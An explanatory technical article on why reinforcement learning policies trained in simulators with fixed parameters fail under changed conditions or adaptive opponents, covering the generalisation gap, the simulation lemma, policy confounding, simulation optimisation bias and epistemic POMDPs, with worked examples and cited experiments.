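# Why reinforcement learning policies trained on fixed parameters fail when conditions change or an opponent adapts

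## What it means for a policy to overfit to fixed parameters

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Most of this learning takes place in simulators, because an agent may need millions of attempts and real machines are slow, fragile and expensive. A simulator has settings, or parameters, such as the weight of a limb, the friction of a floor, the delay of a sensor or the habits of an opponent. If designers hold these parameters constant throughout training, the agent can overfit to them, meaning that it becomes very good under exactly those conditions but fails when they change.

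### States, actions and returns

At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and yields a number, the reward. The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state. A pendulum makes this concrete. In an experiment by Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the agent has to swing a simulated pendulum up and hold it upright. The state is the pendulum's angle from the upright, θ, together with its angular speed. The action is a torque $u$, and the reward at each instant is $\cos\theta - 1 - 0.04u^2$, which peaks at zero when the pendulum stands upright and the motor is idle. The dynamics are ordinary mechanics:

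$$ml^2\ddot\theta = -\mu\dot\theta + mgl\sin\theta + u$$

Here $g$ is gravity, while the mass $m$, the length $l$ and the friction coefficient $\mu$ are environment parameters, quantities that help to fix the dynamics. (An attacker's strategy can be a parameter in the same sense.)

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish), usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. Many algorithms also train a critic, a second network that predicts the return from a state or action, and adjust the policy towards actions with higher predicted returns.

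For a policy π and parameters ξ, the expected return is

$$J(\pi,\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\xi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the same quantity with a subscript for the whole environment, and remark that reinforcement learning algorithms take that environment as fixed. Splitting off ξ makes the fixed part visible. Ordinary training looks for

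$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\xi_0)$$

where $\xi_0$ stands for the nominal parameters, the single set of values in the simulator. The return at any other ξ does not enter. If two policies do equally well at $\xi_0$, training has no ground for preferring the one that would also cope with a heavier pendulum. If the fragile one does slightly better, training favours it.

In the pendulum experiment, Morimoto and Doya trained two controllers at a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, one by a standard method and one against an artificial disturbance. The standard controller did better at those values, getting the pendulum upright in fewer swings. When they raised the mass to 3 kg and the friction to 0.3, only the controller trained against the disturbance could still swing the pendulum up. Tripling the mass triples the pull of gravity and cuts the acceleration from a given torque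 to a third, so pushes timed for the light pendulum presumably came at the wrong moments. The experiment covered one simulated task and one altered setting, in which both parameters changed together, so it shows that such a failure can happen but not how often.

### Why this differs from memorising the training data

The word "overfitting" comes from supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. A large network can memorise its examples, including their noise, and then do badly on new ones. Researchers usually check for this with a held-out test set from the same source, and usually fix it by training on more data.

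Reinforcement learning agents can overfit too. A simulator is a deterministic program whose only source of randomness is its seed, the number that starts its random-number generator. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) argue in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* that an agent trained on one fixed seed will inevitably memorise, given enough training. To test this, they scrambled the reward by dividing the state space into bins and multiplying the reward in some of them by a random factor between −1 and 1. On Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, agents trained on a single seed learned the scrambled reward. Agents trained on 100 seeds learned the true reward instead, unless every bin was scrambled. In ordinary training, about ten seeds were enough to avoid overfitting on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, and five were enough on Thrower, in which an arm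 throws a ball at a goal.

But those seeds all share the same mass and friction. More seeds improve what Zhang and colleagues call within-task generalisation (performance on fresh episodes from the same simulator), but they don't necessarily improve out-of-task generalisation (performance on another setting of the simulator). A designer can run a million fresh episodes and know $J(\hat\pi,\xi_0)$ to several decimal places, but still have no measurement at any other ξ. Inferring anything about other parameter values from this score requires an assumption about how the return varies with ξ.

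### The generalisation gap

The standard measure of the loss is the generalisation gap, the return under training conditions minus the return under test conditions. For a policy trained at $\xi_0$ and tested at $\xi_1$ it is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=J(\pi,\xi_0)-J(\pi,\xi_1)$$

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the generalisation gap in its general form, which compares average reward over a set of training environments with average reward over a set of test environments. They also list problems with this measure. A policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. A policy also has a gap of zero if it is tested in the same environment it was trained in, which was long the normal arrangement on popular benchmarks such as the Atari games and MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robot-like bodies. And if rewards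 are on different scales in training and testing, the size of the gap means little.

The Thrower results show how far the measure can mislead. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the agent's observations at test time. (Returns on Thrower are negative; nearer zero is better.)

| Training seeds | Return without noise | Return with noise of variance 0.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −99.1 | −114.8 | 15.7 |
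| 100 | −49.8 | −93.7 | 43.9 |

The policy from one seed performs worse in both conditions, yet the gap between training and test performance makes it look far more robust because its lower training score had less room to fall. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test performance as the main measure and the gap as a supplement, useful when matching the training score in deployment matters more than a high average. Test performance also needs a reference point. A heavier pendulum may be harder for any policy to swing up, in which case the fair comparison is with a policy trained on the heavier pendulum.

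### Four kinds of change

Conditions can change in several ways, and a policy can perform well under one change and fail under another. On Thrower, the 100-seed policy lost about 9 points of return when the starting state was multiplied by 100, but 44 points when its observations were noisy.

The simplest change is a constant parameter shift, in which ξ takes a new value and keeps it throughout the episode. For example, a driver picks up a hire car whose brakes grip harder than their own car's, and the brakes stay that way for the whole trip. Kirk and colleagues build their survey on this case. In their central definition, the contextual Markov decision process, a "context" determines the environment and stays fixed within each episode. One of their examples is medical treatment, where each new patient is a new context and reacts differently to the same drug.

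Drift breaks that condition because the parameters change while the policy is in use, so ξ becomes $\xi_t$. For example, a road may be dry when the driver sets off and ice over on the way. A driver who estimates the grip in the first minute and relies on that estimate for the rest of the journey will do well under a constant shift but badly under drift. Tests that change the parameters only between episodes cannot reveal this failure.

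A policy's observations can be corrupted even when the dynamics stay the same. For example, a thermostat hanging in the afternoon sun reads 25 degrees in a room at 18 and leaves the heating off. Here the policy receives a distorted state $\tilde s=D(s)$ instead of the true state $s$. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of test environments, separates this disruption from changes to the environment itself and from disruptions of the action, such as a motor delivering less force than the policy specified. In simulated control tasks, *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) found that agents were more sensitive to disturbed dynamics and observations than to disturbed actions, which even agents with no special training could resist to some extent.

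An adaptive opponent studies π, then picks ξ to make $J(\pi,\xi)$ as low as possible. For example, a burglar watches a night guard for a week, learns that he passes the back door on the hour, and comes at five past. An opponent with a new but fixed habit would only amount to a constant parameter shift. Random variation may almost never hit a policy's one weak spot, whereas an adaptive opponent searches for it. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) makes a similar distinction between accidents and deliberate deception. The four kinds can overlap, since an opponent may corrupt the observations.

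Performance can also fall gradually or suddenly as noise increases. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on two versions of Acrobot, one in which the agent receives the joint angles and speeds as numbers and one in which it sees the screen. For the numerical version with 100 training seeds, the return declined gradually from −107.5 without noise to −111.9, −155.1, −182.8 and −196.8 as the noise variance rose from 0.01 to 0.2, ending in near-total failure. The return for the screen version went from −83.6 without noise to −84.7 at a variance of 0.001, then dropped to −200.3 at 0.002. Almost all of the loss came from that one doubling of the variance, and a test at the lower level alone would have found nothing wrong. The variances are in different units, so the figures do not prove that policies working from images are more fragile in general. The returns are also averages, so a smooth decline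 may hide a growing share of episodes that fail outright.

### Origins of the problem

Engineers worried about inaccurate models long before deep learning. According to Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, optimal control traditionally begins with a mathematical model of the system, whereas reinforcement learning stresses interaction and experience. But an agent trained only in a simulator is interacting with a model, so it too can fail if the model is wrong. In robust control, engineers treat model error as an outside disturbance and design the controller to keep the system stable under any disturbance within a stated bound.

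Morimoto and Doya applied this idea to reinforcement learning in a 2000 conference paper and then in the journal article *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2005). They warned that modelling errors are often correlated over time, so the usual assumption of independent random noise may not hold. To address this, they added a second learner, the "disturber", which looks for the most harmful disturbance while the controller learns to withstand it.

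Deep-learning researchers took up the question in about 2017 and 2018, once their agents had begun to solve the standard benchmarks. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, showed that simple linear policies could compete with neural networks on those benchmarks. They concluded that the usual training and test conditions were very limited and produced "trajectory-centric" policies, tied to a narrow set of paths. Training from more varied starting states gave policies that could recover from large pushes. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported failures on the Atari game Amidar after plausible changes that no adversary had chosen. Packer and colleagues supplied a common test design with three versions of each environment: parameters at their defaults, parameters drawn from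 a range around the defaults, and parameters drawn from outside that range. Training on the second version and testing on the third measures extrapolation, while testing on fresh draws from the second measures interpolation. Robotics researchers had a practical reason to study the problem, which *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites as the "reality gap", the well-known difficulty of moving a policy from a simulator to a physical robot. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, point out that real systems have delays, noise and changing behaviour, whereas the typical simulator offers full visibility and no delay.

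### Remedies and evidence

Researchers have developed three kinds of remedy. Domain randomisation trains the policy on parameters redrawn from a chosen range, usually once per episode. Worst-case training seeks the policy with the best return under the least favourable dynamics in a chosen set. Online adaptation infers the current parameters from recent observations during use and adjusts the actions to suit. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the field in much the same way, except that its third approach gives the agent explicit information about the environment's characteristics during training. Outside a simulator, often nobody can supply that information, so the agent has to infer it.

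Evidence about the failure and its remedies comes from several kinds of work. Mathematical results bound how much return a policy can lose when the dynamics change by a given amount. Simulator experiments change one parameter after training and measure the loss, which isolates causes but only within the simulator. Other researchers freeze a policy and train an attacker against it, or test automated computer-network defenders against attack strategies absent from their training. Trials on real machines are the fewest and the hardest to interpret, because many conditions differ from the simulator at once and the experimenters rarely know the true values of all those conditions.

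## What theory says about a policy tuned to one set of parameters

### A choice between two routes

Suppose a supply truck can reach a camp by two routes. Route A is short, and pays 10 if the truck gets through but −100 if raiders ambush it. Route B is long and safe, and pays 6 every time. If $p$ is the chance of an ambush on route A, the expected returns are

$$J(A,p)=10(1-p)-100p=10-110p,\qquad J(B,p)=6$$

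In a simulator with $p$ fixed at 0.02, route A is worth 7.8, so training correctly picks it over route B. The routes are worth the same when $10-110p=6$, at $p=4/110$, or about 0.036, and route B is better for any higher $p$. If the raiders become more active and $p$ rises to 0.2, route A is worth −12, but a fixed-parameter policy still takes it. The generalisation gap is then 7.8 − (−12) = 19.8 points, and the truck does 18 points worse than it would on route B.

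Training at $p = 0.02$ does not reveal the threshold because it compares only average returns. A third route with a guaranteed return of 7.8 would have the same average as route A but no exposure to raiders. Someone who knows the payoffs can calculate the threshold, but the policy stores only a choice of route and the critic only a number. For a walking robot, nobody can write a formula for the return in terms of floor friction. In practice, experimenters find the threshold by running the policy at other values of $p$ in a parameter sweep. An agent could also treat $p$ as unknown, which turns the task into an epistemic POMDP, but ordinary training does not reward it for doing so.

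### The simulation lemma

Raising $p$ from 0.02 to 0.2 moves 0.18 of the probability from an outcome worth 10 to one worth −100. The outcomes differ by 110 points, so the expected loss is 0.18 × 110 = 19.8, which accounts for the whole gap. The simulation lemma extends this calculation to tasks with many steps, where one mistake affects every later step. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the lemma in 2002, in work on exploration.

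Take two environments with the same states, actions and rewards, where every reward lies between 0 and 1, and run the same policy in both. Let $P$ and $\hat P$ be the probabilities of moving from each state to each next state under that policy. The total-variation distance between them is the share of probability that has to move to turn one set of next-state probabilities into the other. If this distance is at most $d$ in every state, then the expected returns $V(s)$ and $\hat V(s)$ from any starting state $s$ satisfy

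$$|V(s)-\hat V(s)|\le\frac{\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The derivation starts from the fact that the return from a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state, so $V=R+\gamma PV$ and $\hat V=R+\gamma\hat P\hat V$. Subtracting one from the other, and adding and subtracting $\gamma\hat PV$, gives

$$V-\hat V=\gamma(P-\hat P)V+\gamma\hat P(V-\hat V)$$

The term $\gamma(P-\hat P)V$ is the change in return from drawing one next state from $P$ instead of $\hat P$. At most $d$ of the probability moves between states, and each move changes the later return by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest return possible, so this term is at most $\gamma d/(1-\gamma)$. The term $\gamma\hat P(V-\hat V)$ is the difference between $V$ and $\hat V$ from the next state onwards. If $\Delta$ is the largest difference at any state, this term is at most $\gamma\Delta$. Hence $\Delta\le\gamma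 d/(1-\gamma)+\gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma.

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is called the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the return. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the bound grows with the square of this horizon, and that errors in the rewards do much less harm than errors in the dynamics. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps and the largest possible return is 100. If $d$ is 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001, or 99 points out of 100.

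An actual case with the same numbers is less dramatic. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step, and a change in the dynamics gives it a 1% chance per step of falling into a pit, where it earns nothing for ever. It is still out of the pit after $t$ steps with probability $0.99^t$, so its return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(0.99\times0.99)^t=\frac{1}{1-0.9801}\approx50.3$$

The loss is about 49.7 points, half of what the lemma allows. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain the difference. The classic derivation counts a fresh loss of $d$ at every step, as if the whole of the probability were still on its original course, and after 100 steps at 1% it has counted all of it as lost. But an agent already in the pit cannot fall in again. At least $(1-d)^t$ of the probability is still on course after $t$ steps, which is 37% after 100 steps. Counting this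 way, Lobel and Parr obtain the bound

$$|V(s)-\hat V(s)|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-d)}$$

for equal rewards, and prove that no smaller bound can hold in general, because the pit attains it exactly. With γ at 0.99 the two bounds compare as follows.

| Distance $d$ per step | Classic bound on the loss | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
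| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

No policy can lose more than 100 points here, so the classic bound of 990 is uninformative. Under the sharper bound, a 1% change per step can still halve the return. The same change matters far less over a short horizon. With γ at 0.9, the largest return is 10 and the sharper bound is 0.83, about 8% of it.

The same reasoning applies when the opponent changes. In *CyberWorld*, a study of automated network defence, Masukawa, Yun and colleagues (2026) split the defender's environment into fixed mechanisms, such as protocols and software weaknesses, and the attacker's choice of action. They prove that if the mechanisms stay the same, the dynamics the defender faces cannot shift by more than the attacker's strategy does. For a fixed defender and rewards between $-R$ and $R$, the return changes by at most $2\gamma Rd/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $d$ is the largest distance between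 the old and new attackers' action probabilities. The factor of 2 appears because negative rewards double the range. They add that this does not establish how much new experience a defender would need to adapt.

In practice $d$ is often 1, and then the lemma guarantees almost nothing. An attacker that always targets the mail server and one that always targets the payroll database have no action in common, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum. The same problem arises in physics simulators. In the pendulum task, the current state and the torque fully determine the next state, so a slightly heavier pendulum ends up at a slightly different angle. The total-variation distance between two different deterministic outcomes is 1, however close together they are. A useful bound for such systems has to depend on how far apart the states are, and it requires the assumption that nearby states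 lead to nearby states. Lobel and Parr cite work along those lines by Asadi and colleagues (2018).

Even where $d$ is small, an upper bound on the loss does not prove that any loss will occur. If the 1% chance leads to another state with the same rewards and the same future, $d$ is still 0.01 but the return does not change. If it leads to a better state, the return rises. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) separates the "reality gap", the difference between the simulator and the world, from the "performance gap", the difference between one policy's returns in the two. It notes that a simulator need not copy the world exactly for policies to transfer well.

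The lemma also holds for every policy, robust or fragile, so it cannot explain why training produces a fragile one. Lobel and Parr do give a bound for the policy that is optimal in the wrong environment. That policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the bound for a single policy, since the simulator may have overestimated the policy it selected and underestimated the best one. In the route example, all of the error comes from route A, which loses 19.8 points while route B loses none. Subtracting the 1.8 points by which route A won in training gives the shortfall of 18. A robust Markov decision process, the formal setting for worst-case training, includes the possible error in the problem itself.

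### States the policy seldom visits

Why a fixed-parameter policy should be fragile becomes clearer from where it spends its time. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use a standard measure of this, the discounted occupancy

$$\rho_\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s)$$

which is the share of its discounted time that the policy π spends in state $s$. They pair it with the performance difference lemma, an exact formula for the difference in return between two policies in the same environment:

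$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A_\pi(s,a)\right]$$

The advantage $A_\pi(s,a)$ is how much the expected return changes if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$, instead of following $\pi$ throughout. So a bad action lowers the return in proportion to how often the policy visits the state where it takes that action.

Suppose a walking robot responds badly to stumbles and loses 50 points each time. If it stumbles once in a hundred training episodes, it loses an average of half a point per episode, which ordinary variation between episodes can easily hide. If the floor becomes slippery and the robot stumbles once in every episode, it loses 50 points per episode. The policy is the same, and the loss is larger only because the occupancy has changed.

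Successful training makes the problem worse. A robot stumbles often while learning to walk, but once it walks well it collects almost no new experience of stumbling. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes how an agent follows a narrower range of paths as it settles on a policy, and so trains on the same transitions repeatedly. Because a neural network uses the same weights for all states, these later updates can also overwrite what the agent learned earlier about states it no longer visits. The paper cites MuJoCo experiments by Lan and colleagues (2023), in which well-trained agents performed badly when they started from states outside their usual paths. This is consistent with Rajeswaran and colleagues' finding that varying the starting states helps.

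### Policy confounding

Besides leaving a policy short of practice, a narrow range of paths can teach it to ignore information it needs, because something else can substitute for that information on its usual path. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. In statistics, confounding means that a hidden common cause makes two unrelated things vary together. Here, the common cause is the policy itself.

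The main example is a grid world called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, then travels through the maze to a green or a purple goal. It sees its location at every step and can remember past observations. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal and −1 for reaching the other, with 0.1 subtracted for each step. While the agent is still wandering, it has to remember the signal to know which goal to choose. Once it has settled on one path for green and a separate path for purple, it can infer from its location alone which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal without losing reward.

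Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze with PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns only from the current policy's recent episodes. They then tested the agents in a version with ice in the middle, which makes an agent slide between the upper and lower paths. The return dropped because agents that had slid off their usual path could no longer pick the correct goal. An agent that remembered the signal would have picked the correct goal without any knowledge of ice, since both paths had been open in the original maze.

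The formal definition compares what the agent observes with what an experimenter would find by intervening. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state that the agent's policy takes into account. The policy π confounds this representation if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\ne R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

or if the same mismatch holds for the prediction of the next state. The operator "do" means setting $\Phi(s)$ by hand and considering every state that fits it, including states that π never visits. In the maze, an agent that follows the best policy and arrives at the green goal always receives +1, because it goes there only after a green signal. An experimenter who places the agent at the green goal will see +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

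To check that the agents had stopped using the signal, Suau and colleagues gave the policy network the same history twice, once with the true signal and once with the colours swapped, and measured how much the action probabilities differed. Before training, the swap made almost no difference anywhere. After 10,000 steps, it made a large difference in the top right corner of the maze, near the goals. By 100,000 steps, that difference had disappeared, and the signal affected the policy only at the start. The agents had learned to use the signal where it mattered, then lost that ability through further training under the same conditions.

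Two more grid worlds test the idea. In Key2Door the agent must collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other, but its observations do not show whether it has the key. During training it always starts at the key end, so whenever it is near the door, it already has the key. In the test it starts in the second-to-last cell without the key. In Diversion the agent observes the full state, eight binary digits that give its column and row. But its usual path runs along the top row, so it can ignore the digit for the row until a diversion sign forces it onto the bottom row.

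In all three worlds, the PPO agents' test return first rose along with their training return, then fell as they settled on a path. Agents trained with DQN, which learns from a store of past experience gathered under many earlier policies, kept an optimal return in both the training and test versions. PPO and DQN differ in other ways, so changing only the size of the store is a better test of its effect. When the store held the latest 10,000 experiences instead of 100,000, the DQN agents' test return in the Frozen T-Maze fell as well. Store size also affected the results in the other two worlds.

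Random actions helped in some cases. DQN agents with the small store did well on the ice if they kept taking random actions 10% of the time until the end of training, and PPO agents did not decline when random actions replaced 20% of the ones they chose. Similar changes helped in Diversion but not in Key2Door. Random variation only breaks a false association if it produces cases where the association fails, and in Key2Door it presumably produced too few, because an agent that starts beside the key rarely reaches the door without it, even when it moves erratically.

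A policy may even rely on a feature that has nothing to do with the task. In *Bad Habits*, Suau and colleagues describe a maze in which the agent sees both its location and a clock. If it always starts in the same cell and takes the same route, its location depends only on the time, so it can choose every action by the clock. A single delay would then make it take every later action in the wrong cell. They cite similar findings in larger environments. Song and colleagues (2020) found agents using background clouds and the game timer as cues, and Machado and colleagues (2018) noted that memorised sequences of actions can score highly on Atari games because the games play out identically each time. The experiments in *Bad Habits* use only small grid worlds built to show the effect, and the paper leaves open how common it is in realistic tasks.

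### Profiting from the simulator's errors

Simulator errors can cause problems even before conditions change, though the discussion so far has assumed an accurate simulator. No simulator exactly matches the conditions it is meant to copy, and optimisation tends to favour policies that exploit the mismatch, so they score higher in simulation than they do in practice.

For example, two policies might each earn 10 on the real machine, while the simulator scores each one 2 points too high or too low, with equal chance and independently. Each score is right on average, but training keeps the policy with the higher score. At least one policy scores 12 in three cases out of four, so the winning score averages 11, even though the policy would earn only 10 on the real machine. With ten such policies, the winning score averages almost 12. The more policies the search can choose from, the more likely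 it is to pick one because the simulator scored it too high.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. They assume that the true parameters ξ are unknown and come from some distribution. Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's expected return averaged over that distribution, and $\hat J_n(\pi)$ its average over $n$ simulators with parameters drawn from it. The bias is

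$$b_n=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\pi\hat J_n(\pi)\right]-\max_\pi J(\pi)\ \ge 0$$

The bias $b_n$ cannot be negative. In any draw of simulators, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the truly best policy π*. Averaged over draws, the highest score is therefore at least $J(\pi^*)$, the average score of π*. The policy that training picks is worth no more than π*, so its score exceeds its true value by at least $b_n$ on average. Muratore and colleagues also prove that the bias never grows as $n$ increases, so it is largest in ordinary training on nominal parameters, where $n=1$.

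They illustrate it with a passenger in a catapult who is on either Mars or Venus, does not know which, and wants to be thrown as low as possible. The passenger can only adjust the extension θ of the spring, and the height of the flight is

$$h=\frac{k(\theta-x)^2}{2mg}$$

where $m$ is the mass and the stiffness $k$, the pre-extension $x$ and the gravity $g$ depend on the planet. An optimiser that sees a simulation of Mars alone sets θ equal to the Martian $x$ and predicts a height of zero. On Venus the same setting throws the passenger into the air. Even with 30 random draws of the two planets, Muratore and colleagues calculate an average bias of about 0.9 metres.

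The proof concerns an average over many draws and assumes that the real system comes from the same distribution as the simulators. A particular simulator may underestimate how well a policy will do on the real machine, for example if it has too much friction. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the chosen distribution covers a real system.

Muratore and colleagues' hardware trials agree with the theory but do not isolate the bias. They trained policies on a single nominal model for two machines, one that keeps a ball at the centre of a plate and one that keeps a pole upright on a cart. The policies solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial. Muratore and colleagues suspect that the cause was the value of the friction coefficient in the ball trials and worn plastic gearing in the pole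 trials. Either problem could make a policy fail even if it had not exploited errors in the simulation.

Simulation can also overstate a policy's performance for reasons unrelated to optimisation. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a set of object-handling tasks for a robot arm, every policy's success rate was 9 to 31 percentage points higher in simulation than on the real robot. One policy put an object into a bin in nine out of nine simulated attempts but only three out of nine real ones. Much of the difficulty with the bin tasks arose because the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock aside. Such an error raises the simulated score of any policy that touches the bin, however the policy was trained.

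A policy probably has the most opportunities to exploit its simulator when the simulator is itself a neural network. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained policies inside such a simulator of a four-legged robot and tested them in a separate, hand-built physics model, not on a real robot. Policies from the published simulator could walk. Policies from every simulator that Singh trained from scratch fell over or stood still, even though one of those simulators predicted the test physics more accurately one step ahead than the published one. Singh also fine-tuned 18 copies of the published simulator on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted better than the original both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced failing policies.

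One likely reason is that a simulator that is accurate on recorded motion may be inaccurate in the states an optimised policy reaches. The published recordings contain ten episodes, and the robot does not fall in any of them. The simulator's fall predictor also trains only on recorded states, never on the simulator's own drifting predictions. During policy training, a fall counts only if the fall predictor detects it, so a policy can keep collecting reward for walking in states where the predictor misses a fall. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes versions of the simulation lemma that measure the simulator's error over the states visited by the policy that gathered the data. Optimisation moves the new policy away from those states, towards any with a higher predicted return, whether or not the prediction is right.

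## How overconfident behaviour arises

A policy that fails after conditions change often gives no sign of trouble. The supply truck sets off on route A just as promptly when the chance of an ambush is 0.2 as when it is 0.02. Researchers call this overconfidence, but the word also covers inflated predictions of return and developers' misplaced trust in test scores. These three problems have different causes, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

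### Three meanings of overconfidence

Decisive action in unfamiliar conditions is the most visible kind of overconfident behaviour. Experimenters can measure it from the probability of the policy's most likely action, or from behaviour, such as how fast a simulated car drives among obstacles. Either measurement means little without a comparison, because decisive action is often correct. For example, a truck that always takes route B is as decisive as one that always takes route A, but route B is the right choice at $p=0.2$.

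A critic is overconfident when it predicts more return than the policy goes on to collect. To measure this, experimenters note the prediction $\hat Q(s_i,a_i)$ at $n$ moments, let the policy continue, and record the return $G_i$ that follows each one. The average error is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat Q(s_i,a_i)-G_i\right)$$

and a positive value means that the critic is too optimistic. An average of zero can still hide large errors if the critic predicts too much in dangerous states and too little in safe ones. A test of calibration therefore groups the predictions by size and checks each group separately. If the critic is well calibrated, the moments at which it predicts a return of about 10 bring about 10 on average.

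Developers are overconfident when they expect a policy to score as well in use as it did in static tests, where the conditions and the opponent stay fixed. The generalisation gap measures this overconfidence, and a network defender that has faced only a fixed list of attacks is clearly at risk of it. This can happen even when the critic is not at fault. For example, its prediction for route A is exact at $p=0.02$, but someone may wrongly rely on it at $p=0.2$.

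A deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state, can look confident even when that action is barely better than the alternative. With $p$ at 0.02, route A beats route B by 1.8 points, but with $p$ at 0.035 it wins by only 0.15. Training returns the same policy in both cases because it selects the higher-scoring route, whatever the margin. The choice also doesn't reflect how well the designer knew $p$. Random actions don't reliably indicate doubt either, since designers often give PPO agents a bonus for randomness simply to keep them exploring.

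### What limited training leaves hidden

Training can produce a decisive policy even where more careful behaviour would get more reward. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. The map always shows the right enclosure, and the robot can learn to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But the robot will misread some new maps, and if it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, it would find the otters more often by looking through the windows.

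The robot can see the whole map, but it has seen too few maps to work out how to read them all. By the usual definition nothing in this task is hidden, but Ghosh and colleagues treat the missing knowledge as a hidden part of the state. A task with states, actions, dynamics and rewards is called a Markov decision process (MDP), or a partially observed MDP (POMDP) if the agent cannot observe the whole state. Limited training creates an epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" means "concerning knowledge").

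Let $D$ be the training experience and $P(M\mid D)$ the probability of each possible environment $M$ given that experience. Every episode begins with a random draw of $M$ from this distribution. The environment then stays the same until the episode ends, and the agent observes the state within $M$ but never $M$ itself. A policy's expected return is

$$J_{\mathrm{po}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

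If the initial assumptions about which environments are likely hold, this equals the policy's expected return at test time. Ordinary training instead maximises the return in a single environment built from the training data.

The truck's choice can change once the designer accounts for uncertainty about the raiders. Suppose the raiders have probability $q$ of being active, in which case $p=0.2$, and are otherwise quiet, with $p=0.02$. Route A is then worth $7.8-19.8q$ on average, and route B is better when $q$ exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. At $q=0.1$, route B is better on average even though route A is the better choice in 90% of the possible environments.

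Ghosh and colleagues prove that the mismatch can be far worse. In their construction, one action earns 1 point per step in most environments and loses $c$ points in the rest, while doing nothing always earns zero. If 1% of environments are bad and $c$ is 199, always taking the action is optimal in 99% of environments but loses an average of 1 point per step. Tossing a coin to choose between the two actions loses only half a point. They also show that the action that is best on average may not be the best in any single environment. For example, if raiders wait on one of two short roads and nobody knows which, a safe longer road can be the best choice on average, even though the short road without raiders would be better.

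The epistemic POMDP suits a constant parameter shift, because $M$ does not change during an episode. It covers drift or an adaptive opponent only if the designer builds the drift or the opponent's behaviour into $M$. It also relies on $P(M\mid D)$ assigning some probability to the conditions that arise. For a policy trained on fixed parameters, that probability has to come almost entirely from the designer's prior assumptions.

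### An agent that repeats the same wrong guess

To show the problem in a trained agent, Ghosh and colleagues made a guessing game from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent sees one picture and names a category. A correct answer scores 0 and ends the episode. A wrong answer scores −1, and the agent guesses again for the same picture, up to 20 guesses. They trained an agent with DQN on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones.

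The agent either guessed correctly on the first try or gave the same wrong answer every time. The picture does not change after a wrong guess, so a deterministic policy that depends only on the picture repeats its answer. Training gave the agent no reason to do otherwise, because an agent that labels every training picture correctly never needs a second guess.

Ghosh and colleagues compared the DQN agent with two variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and another that worked through the categories from most to least likely. All three did equally well in training, but the DQN agent did worst on new pictures because, under the game's rules, it loses 20 points when its first guess is wrong. The random guesser loses about 9 on average, and the variant that works through the categories loses at most 9.

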